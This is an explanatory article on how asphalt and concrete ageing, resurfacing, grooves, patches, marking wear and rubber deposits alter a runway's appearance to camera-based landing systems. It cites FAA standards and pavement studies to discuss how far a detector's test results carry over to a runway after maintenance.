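# How pavement materials, wear and maintenance change a runway's appearance to landing cameras

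## How runway surfaces, markings and landing cameras work

A vision-based landing system uses a camera on the aircraft to find the runway and work out where the aircraft is in relation to it. Trained neural networks do most of this work. Such a system is attractive because it relies on the runway's appearance, so it needs no radio equipment on the ground and, as Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, does not rely directly on satellite navigation.

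Suppose a runway detector, a neural network that marks where the runway lies in a camera image, passes its tests at an airport. Eight months later, the airport lays new asphalt over the whole runway and paints fresh markings on it. The runway's length, heading and position stay the same, and so does the software. But the surface that was grey in the test images is now black, the rubber streaks are gone, and the paint is brighter than in any of those images. It is unclear whether the test result still applies to the resurfaced runway.

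### Pavement and paint

Most runways are made of asphalt or concrete. Asphalt is crushed stone bound with bitumen, a black petroleum product. It starts out nearly black and turns grey as the bitumen weathers and the stone shows through. Concrete, which engineers call Portland cement concrete, is pale from the start and has a pattern of joints because crews cast it in slabs. The main runway markings are white on both materials, so they stand out sharply on new asphalt but much less on concrete or old asphalt.

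In the United States, the layout of runway markings follows *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. The current edition, numbered 150/5340-1M, dates from May 2019 and was amended once, in December 2020. Compliance is voluntary in principle but mandatory for projects funded by federal airport grants or passenger facility charges.

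Runways with precision approaches, which pilots can fly in poor visibility, have the fullest set of markings. On a runway of the standard 150-foot (45.7 m) width, an arriving aircraft passes over them in roughly this order. The threshold is the line where the landing surface begins. The threshold markings, sometimes called the piano, start 6 m beyond it and consist of twelve white lengthwise stripes, each 45.7 m long and 1.75 m wide. The runway's number comes next, in figures 18.3 m tall, followed by the centreline, which has 36.5 m dashes and 24.3 m gaps. The aiming point markings, about 311 m past the threshold, are two solid rectangles 45.7 m long and 9.1 m wide, one on each side of the centreline. Groups of one, two and three thinner bars, at intervals of 152 m, mark the touchdown zone, where most aircraft first meet the ground. Side stripes at least 0.9 m wide run along both edges of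 the runway.

Many runways don't have the full set of markings. The FAA requires touchdown zone markings only on precision runways. It requires side stripes only on precision runways and on others where part of the pavement's width may be unusable. A small runway for visual approaches can have little more than a number and a centreline.

White paint is hard to see on pale pavement, so the FAA also requires a black border at least 15 cm wide around most of these markings where the surface is light. Markings on concrete need the border at any age. Those on asphalt generally need it only after two years, when the surface has usually paled. Asphalt changes colour faster at some airports than at others, so markings that fade early need borders sooner, and markings on new asphalt that is already light need them immediately. The FAA does not require borders around side stripes, but strongly recommends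 them for all markings not covered by the requirement.

Under this rule, an airport that resurfaces an old asphalt runway may leave the borders off the new markings and add them up to two years later. The runway's appearance to a camera then changes abruptly twice, and the pavement slowly pales in between. The borders also help to date a picture. The FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2013) clarified that markings on light pavement must have them and gave certificated airports two years to comply, so an aerial photograph from before late 2015 may show a US concrete runway without any.

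### From image to position

Many designs divide the job into three stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a large set of simulated and satellite approach images, takes this arrangement from the company Daedalean. First, the detector draws a box around the runway and the software crops the image to it. A second network then finds keypoints inside the crop, usually the runway's four corners. Finally, pose estimation uses an ordinary geometric calculation to turn the keypoints into the camera's position and orientation relative to the runway.

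Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the crop taken from the detector's box has to contain the whole runway, because pose estimation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The crop also has to be tight, because a loose one loses precision when the software rescales it. Distance limits what the detector can use to place the box. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, according to Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Each pixel then covers more than four metres of a standard runway's width, and the threshold stripes merge into one pale block. The detector is left with a long straight-sided shape, its brightness against the grass, a few light patches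 of paint and perhaps a dark smear of rubber, and maintenance can change all of these except the shape.

Keypoints depend on finer detail. In *LARD*, the predecessor of *LARD 2.0*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) chose the runway's four corners as labels because a person can mark them on any photograph without knowing anything about the camera. But a corner can mean the corner of the pavement or the corner of the paint. For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate detector on 500 hand-labelled pictures of pianos (the blocks of threshold stripes) seen from above, and used the two lower corners of its box as runway corners. On the FAA layout, the corners of the paint and pavement are in different places, because the stripes start 6 m past the threshold and the outermost ones stop about 1.8 m short of the edge of a standard runway.

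Valentin and colleagues separated the internal signals of a keypoint network into components and looked at which parts of images activated each one. They classed components that were about equally active in pictures from four image sources as "content", and those tied to one or two sources as "style". The content examples they show respond to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while the style examples respond to rendering artefacts and surface textures. The researchers want a network to rely on content, which is sensible, but runway maintenance changes features in both groups. New asphalt changes the surface texture and the contrast at the tarmac's edge, and repainting changes the threshold markings.

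When the aircraft is close to the ground, the runway's near corners leave the image, but a line remains usable when its ends are out of view. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) therefore had a single network predict the runway's four boundary edges and its centreline as well as its four corners. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and in this design the network finds boxes, corners and lines in one pass, which merges the first two stages. Predicting the centreline also makes detection depend more on paint, since the centreline exists only as paint or, at most, as a joint between slabs.

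The last stage works only from coordinates. It pairs each keypoint in the image with the surveyed position of the same point on the ground, then solves for the camera position that would produce that view, a calculation called Perspective-n-Point. In the system that Klushyn and colleagues describe, a filter then combines this position with data from other navigation sensors. The runway surface can still affect the result through bad keypoints or wrong stored coordinates. Valentin and colleagues estimate that keypoint errors of more than two pixels can put the computed position out by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners that was typically wrong by a few metres, and found that the error could be larger where crews had renewed the markings.

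When the networks detect several candidate runways in an image, the pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) keeps only the one with the highest confidence score for the geometry step, provided that the score clears a minimum. At an airport with parallel runways, resurfacing one of them could change which one the pipeline selects, even if the detector still finds both.

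### What a test result covers

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. The ODD for *LARD 2.0* covers approaches from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, within 3 degrees either side of the centreline. It requires good weather and a runway with a piano, the set of stripes painted at the threshold. It sets no limits on the age of the pavement, the condition of the paint or the amount of rubber on the surface.

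Validation means testing that a trained model performs as required in its stated conditions. Researchers usually do this with airports left out of the training data. Fritsch and colleagues, for example, trained on 6,730 real images from 95 airports and kept ten other airports for the final test. Such a split shows whether a network has merely memorised particular runways, but it does not test whether the network still works on a runway from its training data after that runway has been resurfaced.

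A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train or test a model and those it receives in service. It can happen well inside the operational design domain (ODD). A freshly resurfaced runway can still have its threshold markings (the "piano"), be seen in perfect weather and meet every other stated condition, yet look unlike any runway in the test images. Valentin and colleagues warn that performance on a finite test set may be a poor guide to performance on inputs the set does not cover. Klushyn and colleagues left their trained network unchanged partly because a change in its predictions could require renewed evaluation or certification. Resurfacing may also change a network's predictions, because it changes the images the network receives.

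The usual score for a detector is average precision, or AP. Zouzou and colleagues set out the calculation. It starts with the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, called intersection over union (IoU): the area that the boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Two ratios follow:

- precision = correct boxes ÷ all predicted boxes
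- recall = correct boxes ÷ all true runways

The evaluator ranks the predictions from most to least confident and recomputes precision and recall after each one. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

If a detector makes four predictions for four runways and, ranked by confidence, all but the third are correct, precision after each prediction is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and recall is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. One common way to calculate average precision (AP) from the precision-recall curve is to take eleven evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1 and average the best precision available at each level or higher. In this example, that precision is 1 at the first six levels, 0.75 at the next two and 0 at the last three, which the detector can't reach because it missed a runway. The AP is therefore 0.68. With several classes of object, mAP is the mean of their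 APs, and "mAP@50:95" averages mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

AP can miss two problems that matter for maintenance. A predicted box can overlap the true one very well and still cut off a corner of the runway, so Zouzou and colleagues also check that the prediction encloses the whole runway. AP also pools results from the whole test set. *LARD 2.0* covers 260 airports, so if a detector began to miss a single resurfaced runway, its overall score would barely drop.

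### Slow changes and sudden ones

Some changes in a runway's appearance are gradual, as asphalt pales, paint fades and tyres leave rubber. Others happen over a night or a few weeks of work. The two-year guide for black borders is a federal figure, but most other timing depends on traffic, climate, condition and budget. The FAA ties several of its newer marking rules to an airport's next repainting project instead of to a date.

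| Event | Pace | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt pales | Gradual | Continuous; US guide treats it as light after two years |
| Paint fades | Gradual | Continuous until the next repaint |
| Rubber builds up | Gradual | With every landing, mostly in the touchdown zone |
| Repainting | Sudden | Varies with wear and the airport's own schedule |
| Adding black borders | Sudden | Within two years of new dark asphalt, sooner if markings fade |
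| Rubber removal | Sudden | As deposits require; more often on busy runways |
| Patching | Sudden, local | Irregular, as damage appears |
| Resurfacing | Sudden, whole runway | Usually many years apart |

Sudden changes to a runway mostly reverse gradual ones, so its contrast tends to decline slowly and then jump back up. A set of test images shows the runway at one point in that cycle. The age of the images matters for gradual change, but it also matters whether they were taken before or after maintenance work, which can change the runway's appearance more in one day than gradual change did in the preceding three years.

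Removing old markings can also change how a runway looks. The FAA wants crews to strip off unneeded markings with water, shot, sand or chemicals, because painting over a marking preserves its shape, which has misled pilots. Crews have to clear a rectangle larger than the marking so that no outline remains. For instance, they can remove all the threshold stripes on one side of the centreline as a single block, which may leave a large clean rectangle on a weathered surface.

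Repainting can move the markings. On runways with a white bar across the threshold, earlier US practice was to start the threshold stripes (the "piano") 30 feet past the threshold instead of 20. The current rule is 20 feet with or without the bar. If an airport re-marks such a runway to the new standard, the stripes move 3 m closer to the threshold, and a system that takes its corners from the stripes will find them 3 m from their stored coordinates.

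## Measured change in pavement: asphalt, concrete, grooves, patches and new surfaces

The FAA's two-year guide for adding black borders assumes that asphalt pales at a fairly predictable rate. Road measurements confirm that it pales, but the rate and final shade vary considerably from place to place. Researchers took these measurements to study urban heat or road repair. Airports have better records of other things, such as groove size and how long surface treatments last.

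### Brightness by age

Road engineers usually report albedo, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects across the whole solar spectrum. Albedo is an imperfect guide to what a camera records because less than half of sunlight is visible, and two surfaces of the same colour can have very different albedos. The National Center for Asphalt Technology's *Quantifying Pavement Albedo* (2019) describes a "cool" black surface with an albedo about 0.40 higher than that of ordinary black. A landing camera also sees the runway at a very shallow angle, where a smooth surface can reflect like a dull mirror. Most pavement is too rough for that, but new asphalt is fairly smooth.

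The US Federal Highway Administration funded that study, in which two teams took readings between 2013 and 2016 in seven places in the central and eastern United States. They aimed to measure five asphalt and five concrete roads in each place, aged from under a year to over thirty years. Each reading covered a circle with a radius of 3.7 m, which included both the wheel paths and the middle of the lane. Even under clear skies, the readings commonly varied by 2% to 3%.

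The study lists albedo and age for 27 asphalt and 26 concrete roads. The average albedo for each age group follows, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Age of surface | Asphalt | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| One year or less | 0.09 (0.06–0.11), 5 roads | 0.30 (0.23–0.37), 3 roads |
| 2 to 9 years | 0.13 (0.09–0.18), 10 roads | 0.25 (0.14–0.38), 12 roads |
| 10 years or more | 0.16 (0.10–0.25), 12 roads | 0.20 (0.13–0.33), 11 roads |

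New concrete reflects more than three times as much sunlight as new asphalt, but after ten years the ratio falls to about 1.3. The National Center for Asphalt Technology says the reflectances of the two materials converge over roughly 15 years. *Cool Pavements* (2024), an overview of reflective paving, gives similar reflectances of about 0.05 for new asphalt, rising to as much as 0.15 with age and dirt, and up to 0.35 for standard concrete.

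A test set for a runway detector that includes only one old asphalt runway and one old concrete runway may not cover the full range of pavement brightness, because the two may be closer to each other in brightness than either is to new asphalt. Based on the averages above, resurfacing an old asphalt road cuts the sunlight it reflects by almost half.

The teams visited each place for only about a week, though, so the averages come from different roads of different ages, not from the same roads over time. In Texas they measured 0.25 on a ten-year-old asphalt road and 0.10 on a seventeen-year-old one, the reverse of the general trend. Age explains part of a road's brightness, and local materials and traffic explain much of the rest.

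### Why asphalt pales

The bitumen that coats the stones in new asphalt loses its oily components and hardens when exposed to oxygen, sunlight and heat, while tyres and weather wear it away. Wear appears to be the main cause of the early change in albedo. In laboratory tests, artificially ageing the bitumen left albedo at about 0.05, while abrading the surface raised it.

For *Spectral characteristics of asphalt road aging and deterioration*, Herold and Roberts (2005) measured the reflectance of roads around Santa Barbara and Goleta, California, in February 2004, using a spectrometer held a metre above the surface. A recently paved road, still sealed with bitumen, reflected little at any wavelength. An old, eroded road reflected more at every wavelength, and the increase was largest in the infrared, at over 10 percentage points. A camera that records only visible light would therefore record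 a smaller increase than the one measured in the infrared.

Herold and Roberts found that the spectra of one-year-old and three-year-old roads differed about as much as those of three-year-old roads and roads of ten years or more, so much of the change comes early. Over the same two intervals, a standard index of pavement condition, on which 100 is best, fell from 100 to 86 and then to 32. An asphalt surface can therefore keep deteriorating for years without looking much brighter.

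The National Center for Asphalt Technology fitted a formula to its own asphalt roads, and it has the same shape:

albedo = (0.0001 × C + 0.0033) × ln(age) + 0.0001 × C + 0.0812

Age is in years, and C is the greyscale value of the coarse stone, which ranged from about 40 for the darkest stone in the study to 230 for the palest. With mid-grey stone (C = 100), the formula gives an albedo of 0.09 at one year, 0.12 at ten and 0.13 at twenty. With pale stone (C = 200), it gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.17. Because albedo depends on the logarithm of age, it rises as much between years one and three as between years three and nine, which agrees well with the Californian spectra.

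The formula is much less reliable for a single road. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.029, about as large as the ten-year rise it predicts for mid-grey stone, so an airport can't use it to predict how bright its runway will be in a given year. It does suggest that the colour of the local stone matters, and that testing a detector at airports with dark stone covers a narrower range of old asphalt than the ages of the runways would imply.

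Asphalt also changes colour slightly as it ages. Jin, a remote-sensing researcher in China, measured roads between 400 and 900 nm (visible light and some infrared). The slope of the reflectance curve went from negative to positive with age, so old asphalt reflects relatively more red than blue. The new road in California already had a rising curve, so the two studies disagree about new asphalt, but in both the difference in reflectance between long and short wavelengths grows with age.

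Runways may not lighten at the rate measured on roads. Cars drive over the same two tracks in a lane thousands of times a day, whereas tyres rarely touch the outer parts of a runway. If wear causes most of the lightening, those parts should stay dark for longer. The FAA's two-year guide suggests that runways still lighten fairly soon, but it is a rule for painting borders, not a measurement.

Traffic also leaves a pattern. In *Tire abrasion induced patterns of pavement reflectivity characteristics from lab to field*, Weng, Leng and colleagues (2025) compared the wheel tracks of eight expressway sections with the pavement beside them, before and after preventive maintenance. They measured laser reflections, which correlated well with optical reflectivity. Maintenance changed the overall brightness and also reversed the pattern. The wheel tracks were darker than their surroundings on the old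 surface and brighter on the new one, presumably because tyres had begun to expose the stone in the tracks first. On a runway, rubber would complicate this pattern in the touchdown zone.

### Why concrete darkens

New concrete has a pale surface layer of cement paste, and most later changes darken it. Oil, soil and tyre rubber particles stain the surface. Algae, mould and bacteria grow on it, and chemical reactions discolour the paste.

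The sources disagree about how much wear changes concrete. According to *Cool Pavements*, traffic doesn't wear the cement off concrete the way it wears the bitumen off asphalt, so the cement's colour remains the main influence on the concrete's appearance. The National Center for Asphalt Technology counts abrasion by traffic among the main causes of change. Laboratory work gives the Center's view some support, since severe artificial abrasion darkened concrete samples more than simulated weathering or soiling did, but that abrasion was far harsher than ordinary traffic.

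The albedo of concrete changes slowly. In the curves that the National Center for Asphalt Technology fitted to its concrete roads, albedo falls from 0.36 to 0.31 in Iowa and from 0.26 to 0.21 in Indiana between the first year and the tenth. The difference between the two states is larger than the change over those nine years in either state. The centre could not find a general formula for concrete. Neither stone colour nor surface texture predicted albedo well, and the centre concluded that it had missed at least one important variable.

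The centre also suggests that snowploughs keep northern roads pale by scraping them clean every winter. This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The northern asphalt roads in its list also contained the palest stone, which could explain their brightness instead. For concrete, the centre places its four lowest readings in the south, but its list has South Dakota roads at 0.14 and 0.16, both among the four lowest.

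The gradual change in concrete's brightness is probably a smaller problem for a runway detector than the resurfacing of asphalt. Test images of a concrete runway should match its general brightness for some years, unless the airport cleans the surface or covers it with asphalt. An asphalt overlay on old concrete would lower the albedo from about 0.20 to 0.09 and hide the joints between the slabs.

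### Grooves

Airports cut grooves across runways so water can escape from under the tyres of landing aircraft. The FAA's *Measurement, Construction, and Maintenance of Skid-Resistant Airport Pavement Surfaces* (1997) sets the standard groove at 6 mm deep and 6 mm wide, spaced 38 mm apart from centre to centre. Grooves therefore take up about 16% of the surface they cross, and a runway 3,000 m long has nearly 79,000 of them. The grooving covers the full length of the runway but can stop up to 3 m short of each edge. Crews also leave gaps around lights set into the pavement and, on concrete, beside the joints between slabs.

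These dimensions have tolerances and have changed over time. The FAA's *Grooving of Runway Pavements* (1971) allowed any uniform spacing between 29 and 51 mm. The FAA's *Draft AC 150/5320-12D, Measurement and Maintenance of Skid-Resistant Airport Pavement Surfaces* (2016), which was meant to replace the 1997 circular, is now inactive.

Crews groove concrete and asphalt differently. On concrete, they can press the grooves into the wet surface with a vibrating ribbed plate or saw them after it hardens. Before grooving, they also texture the wet concrete, usually by dragging a broom or rough burlap over it, which leaves ridges about 1.5 mm deep. On asphalt, they have to saw the grooves, and the FAA wants them to wait until the asphalt has cured enough to hold its stones in place, which usually takes 30 days. A new asphalt runway can therefore be black and smooth for about a month, then black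 and grooved. If the airport reopens the runway before grooving it, the first aircraft land on a surface that will soon look different at close range.

A landing camera's distance and optics determine whether it can make out a 6 mm groove, but grooves can also affect the image by changing how long the pavement stays wet. Wet pavement is darker than dry. In laboratory tests, wetting lowered the albedo of concrete by an average of 0.23 until the surface dried, more than the difference between new and old concrete. A well-grooved runway should lose its film of water sooner than a worn or smooth one, so two runways that are equally bright when dry may look different for some time after rain. No measurements from the air support this inference.

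Grooves wear down and fill up. The FAA calls for immediate repair when 40% of the grooves have shrunk to half their standard depth or width over a stretch of 457 m. Heavy rubber deposits can completely cover a runway's texture. Rubber causes more trouble on a porous friction course, a thin asphalt layer with open gaps through which rain drains sideways. Once rubber plugs the gaps, crews can't remove it without damaging the layer, so the FAA advises against this surface where more than 91 jets a day land on one runway end. Trapezoidal grooves resist rubber and drain water better than the standard square ones.

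### Patches, crack filling and seals

Between resurfacings, airports repair pavement piecemeal. Damage changes the pavement's brightness even before it is repaired. Herold and Roberts found that severe cracks lowered infrared reflectance by as much as 7 or 8 percentage points, because cracks are shadowed and expose fresher bitumen below the surface. Ravelling, in which stones work loose, made the road brighter. Repairs can also make pavement either darker or brighter.

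| Treatment | What crews apply | Likely appearance on old asphalt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack filling | Liquid asphalt, sometimes with rubber | Thin, very dark lines | Unmeasured; little stone to expose |
| Patch | Fresh asphalt mix | Dark block, like new paving | Fades over years, fastest at first |
| Fog seal | Thin spray of asphalt emulsion | Darker overall | Colour unmeasured; lowers friction for up to a year |
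| Slurry seal | Asphalt emulsion mixed with fine stone | Darker and more even | 2 to 5 years, less where ploughs work |
| Chip seal | Sprayed binder under a layer of stone chips | Brighter, if the chips stay bare | Temporary |

Herold and Roberts measured three of these on roads. Crack filling reflected only about 5% of the light, patches resembled new paving, and chip seal was much brighter than ordinary asphalt. The chip seal result may not apply to airports. Loose chips can damage aircraft, so the FAA suggests holding them down with a fog seal, which would coat the pale stone in black. The table describes how fog and slurry seals should look based on what they contain, because the Californian study did not measure either as a coating for a whole surface.

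Seals change texture as well as colour. The FAA warned in 1971 that slurry and chip seals tend to fill grooves, and told airports not to cover a whole grooved runway with them. Fog seals leave the grooves open. The FAA also wanted crews to regroove patches so that water could still drain across them, and accepted patches slightly higher than the surrounding pavement.

The asphalt formula gives a rough idea of how long a patch stands out. If a crew patches a fifteen-year-old surface with a mix that contains the same mid-grey stone, the patch is darker than its surroundings by 0.037 after one year, 0.018 after five and 0.012 after ten. This assumes that the runway ages like the roads in the study. Different stone in the new mix could leave a permanent difference.

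A few patches would probably matter less to a detector than a new surface, because they leave the runway's outline and most of its area unchanged. They could matter more to a network that looks for keypoints if a straight-edged black patch lies near a runway corner. Patches have less effect at a distance. Herold and Roberts reported that aerial images with 4 m pixels were too coarse to relate a road's spectrum to its condition, and a landing camera several kilometres out has pixels of about that size on the runway.

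### Resurfacing and widening

Designers commonly plan runway pavements for about 20 years of traffic, although the top layer of asphalt may need renewal sooner. In the road study, the oldest asphalt surface was 22 years old and the oldest concrete surface was 32. Over such a period, a runway might have its cracks filled many times and receive several patches and perhaps a seal or two, before one project removes them all.

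Such a project can be quick. At Glacier Park International Airport in Montana, more than 150 workers finished the first phase of a runway rehabilitation in 88 hours, and the primary runway reopened on July 10, 2026, according to KPAX's *Glacier Park International Airport primary reopens runway ahead of schedule* (2026). The remaining work continued in phases. On July 28, Wells (2026) reported in *Glacier Park International Airport's runway rehabilitation project to finish this week* that full operations would return that Friday, after about a month.

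Test images from June and August 2026 would show different surfaces, though taken only weeks apart. Images from the middle of July might show a third state, with only some of the work done. Nobody has published the runway's brightness before and after, but if it matched the asphalt roads above, it would have reflected about 16% of sunlight before the work and about 9% after. Images taken shortly before the work would still have met a rule that test images must be less than a year old.

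Larger projects can close a runway for months. San Francisco International Airport closed runway 1R for repaving in late March 2026, and *SFO Runway Repaving Now Set to Be Completed Early* (Barmann, 2026) gave September 29 as the reopening date. Such a long closure leaves plenty of time to plan new tests, but no aircraft can collect landing images of the finished surface until the runway reopens.

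Plain resurfacing leaves the stored coordinates of the pavement's corners correct, but some projects also change the runway's shape. *Widened FNL runway to reopen this weekend* (Heltzell, 2026) reported in early November that Northern Colorado Regional Airport was about to reopen its main runway, which had been widened during five months of work. Widening moves at least two of the pavement's four corners, so the old coordinates would give a wrong position even if the detector perfectly located the new runway.

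Widening and resurfacing call for different checks. After a widening, the airport's survey data must change, so an operator who follows the published data will clearly see that something is different. Resurfacing at the same width may leave the coordinates unchanged, and a system that checks only for changes in those data would miss the work.

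## Measured change in markings and rubber deposits

Markings on a busy airfield can change within weeks, while asphalt takes years to pale. *Surface Marking Durability Study* (Cyrus, Healey and colleagues, 2019) reports the fullest measurements, from an FAA experiment. The team laid near-identical sets of test stripes at two New Jersey airports, one quiet and one busy, and measured them for a year. Every stripe at Newark, the busy airport, failed, but the main test they failed was of how markings look under a vehicle's lights at night. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to a camera's view of a sunlit runway.

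### What the instruments measure

Crews usually drop glass beads onto wet airport paint. The beads reflect light back towards its source, so a marking looks bright to a driver behind the headlights. Retroreflectivity is the strength of this reflection, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx). The FAA measures it with a road instrument that imitates a driver looking at a line 30 m ahead. The instrument's light arrives only 1.24 degrees above the surface, and its sensor sits 1.05 degrees off the path of the light. Aircraft have no equivalent standard because cockpit heights vary (Previti, Cyrus and Gallagher, 2010, *Airborne Evaluation of Retro-Reflective Beads*).

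By day the sun is seldom directly behind the camera, so the camera receives mostly light that the paint has scattered in all directions, and beads matter much less. At Atlantic City, the quiet airport, new white waterborne paints measured 43 to 50 mcd/m²/lx without beads and 352 to 416 with ordinary beads, but the two should look about equally white in daylight.

A second instrument, the spectrophotometer, is more useful for daytime images. It gives two coordinates for colour, x and y, and a brightness value, Y, which is roughly the percentage of visible light the marking reflects. Previti and colleagues measured new white runway markings at two airports and found Y values between 58 and 80, with an average of 71. Asphalt reflects far less light, even when it is old.

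Inspectors can measure paint coverage by laying a transparent grid of 100 one-inch squares on the marking and counting the squares with no paint in them.

Cyrus (2003) proposed pass/fail limits for all three measurements in *Development of Methods for Determining Airport Pavement Marking Effectiveness*. White markings need a retroreflectivity of at least 100 mcd/m²/lx and yellow ones 70. Paint must cover at least half of the marking, because below that inspectors struggle to tell what it represents. The colour must fall within a set region of a standard chart. A marking fails if it misses any one of these limits.

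The retroreflectivity limits came from road research, and the FAA checked them with only a few observers. Twelve people judged white lines on new asphalt at night. All twelve failed a line measuring 68, ten failed one at 88, and nine passed one at 131, which fits a limit of about 100. Because of heightened airport security, only three people judged the lines on concrete and old asphalt, and their judgments fit the limit poorly. On concrete, all three failed a line at 123 and passed one at 109. On old asphalt, two of the three passed a line at 94 and two failed one at 122. Cyrus recommended more field studies, and the FAA still describes these figures as proposed minimums in its later reports.

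The brightness limits are even looser. Cyrus took the lowest and highest readings in the data, about 29 and 86, as the acceptable range of Y for white. A white marking at the bottom of that range reflects less than half as much light as the average new one, and about as much as new concrete. It could pass the colour test yet be almost invisible on a concrete runway except for its black border.

### A year at Atlantic City and Newark

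Contractors applied six kinds of marking at each airport in April 2017. Three were waterborne paints, and the others were methyl methacrylate, a resin that hardens in place; a structured version of it, splattered on to make a thicker, raised surface; and preformed thermoplastic, which crews melt onto the pavement with a torch. Each stripe was 1.8 m long and 0.3 m wide. For every paint in white, yellow and red, one stripe had no beads and three had different types of bead. The thermoplastic had a mixture of two types, and the black stripes had none. The team returned about once a month until April 2018, averaging six retroreflectivity readings and taking two colour readings per stripe.

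Both airports have cold, wet winters, so the comparison mainly shows the effects of traffic and maintenance. The Atlantic City stripes lay on an FAA ramp that only a shuttle and test aircraft use. The Newark stripes lay on Taxiway N, a high-speed exit from runway 22L that about 51,000 aircraft use each year, or 140 a day. Newark also ploughed the taxiway in winter and blasted rubber off it with water four times during the study.

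Weather alone did little harm to the markings. At Atlantic City, 52% of the stripes had higher retroreflectivity after a year than when new, possibly because wear had uncovered beads that paint had coated. Only one beaded stripe, a red one, fell below the proposed minimum. At Newark, readings fell as rubber built up and rose after each of the earlier cleanings, but never returned to their starting values.

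| Readings at Newark | Condition | Beaded stripes |
|---|---|---|
| One week after painting | First rubber deposits | 16 of 54 below the minimum |
| One month after painting | More rubber | All but one below |
| June 2017 | Recently cleaned | 27 back above |
| September 2017 | Rubber on every stripe | Only two above |
| November 2017 | Recently cleaned | 30 back above |
| April 2018 | Recently cleaned | All below; team ends the test |

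In the last row, unlike the others, cleaning no longer helped. Cyrus and colleagues attributed the lasting loss to aircraft wheels and the cleaning itself, which knocked beads out of the paint. Thermoplastic and the most durable of the waterborne paints held up best but also failed.

For a daytime camera, the rise and fall in readings probably matters more than the final failure. In July 2017 every beaded white stripe of that durable waterborne paint measured below 100, which counts as a failure, yet a photograph from the same visit shows rubber only partly hiding them. Newark cleaned the stripes about a week later, and they all measured above 100 at the next readings. By April 2018, photographs of yellow stripes also showed faded paint, rubber and patches of bare asphalt.

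The white stripes kept their colour at both airports, with one exception at each, while yellow and red faded towards white. The study plots chromaticity (x and y) but not luminance (Y), so black and white fall in almost the same place on its charts. A film of rubber can therefore turn a white stripe dark grey without moving it out of the white region. The charts show that the white paint didn't turn noticeably yellow, but not how bright it stayed. The team also tried two gauges for measuring rubber thickness and gave up on both because the readings did not correlate with rubber removal.

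Six more white stripes, one of each material, were installed in the touchdown zone of Newark's Runway 4R to show how rubber builds up where aircraft land. They are the study's closest match to the markings a landing camera uses, but the written findings don't separate them from the taxiway stripes. The total of 54 beaded stripes appears to include them, since the taxiway layout accounts for only 48. The runway stripes were among the markings that had failed by April 2018. The taxiway results therefore have to be used in place of runway results, although tyres turn and brake on an exit taxiway and skid at touchdown.

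An earlier test at Newark had better results. The FAA's *Airport Safety Research* reports that two thermoplastics laid on concrete there in August 2006 still had acceptable retroreflectivity in a one-year evaluation. The products and pavement differed from those in the later test, and the traffic may have too, so one test at an airport is a poor guide to how fast other markings there will wear.

Cyrus and colleagues planned two more phases, one in the hot, dry climate of Phoenix and one in the hot, wet climate of Orlando or Atlanta. The FAA's *Airport Marking* page lists test markings at Phoenix and Fort Lauderdale and describes the evaluation as continuing. The FAA does not appear to have published results from either airport, so the study lacks a year of data from a hot climate.

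### Uneven wear along a runway

Markings on a real runway get very different amounts of traffic, unlike test stripes, which sit close together. In November 2008, contractors repainted both ends of Runway 13/31 at Atlantic City, using ordinary beads at one end and high-index beads, which return more light, at the other. Previti and colleagues then measured these full-size markings. The readings below, in mcd/m²/lx, are from the first and last months.

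| Marking | Ordinary beads, Dec 2008 to Jul 2009 | High-index beads, Dec 2008 to Jul 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold bar | 398 to 433 | 790 to 752 |
| Threshold stripes | 309 to 251 | 1,086 to 142 |
| Runway number | 448 to 252 | 1,359 to 371 |
| Centreline | 448 to 113 | 994 to 8 |
| Aiming point | 238 to 400 | 599 to 423 |
| Touchdown zone bars | 151 to 465 | 311 to 519 |
| Side stripes | 475 to 276 | 604 to 246 |

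The centreline did worst at both ends. With ordinary beads it fell to 23 in May before partly recovering, and with high-index beads it was down to 5 in June. The touchdown zone bars did well, presumably because they are on either side of the centreline, where most tyres miss them. Each end had its own traffic as well as its own beads, so the table can't show how much of the difference between the columns is due to the beads.

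Previti and colleagues concluded that both kinds of bead settled at similar levels above the proposed minimum, which is true of the averages but not of every marking. In July the seven markings with high-index beads averaged 351, more than three times the minimum, while the centreline measured 8. An average over the whole runway would hide the centreline, the marking most likely to have changed. This matters for a network that predicts the centreline as well as the corners, like the one Fritsch and colleagues built.

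Readings can vary even along a single line. Cyrus's report includes 92 readings that a van-mounted instrument took along the centreline of the same runway some years earlier. Their average of 128 was a pass, but they ranged from 51 to 316, and 29 were below 100. Inspectors who sampled a few dashes could have passed or failed the line depending on which dashes they chose.

### What observers saw from the air

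Previti and colleagues also had observers at Atlantic City fly standard 3-degree approaches to each end of the runway and rate how easy the markings were to detect on a scale from 1 to 7. Markings with ordinary beads scored 5.2 and those with high-index beads scored 5.1. On whether the markings were conspicuous enough to land safely, ordinary beads scored 5.3 and high-index beads 5.5.

The test at Savannah/Hilton Head, in Georgia, allowed a more direct comparison because contractors put ordinary beads on the north side of Runway 10 and high-index beads on the south side. The high-index side was initially about three times as retroreflective. Nine of the ten observers saw no difference, and one thought the high-index side was brighter.

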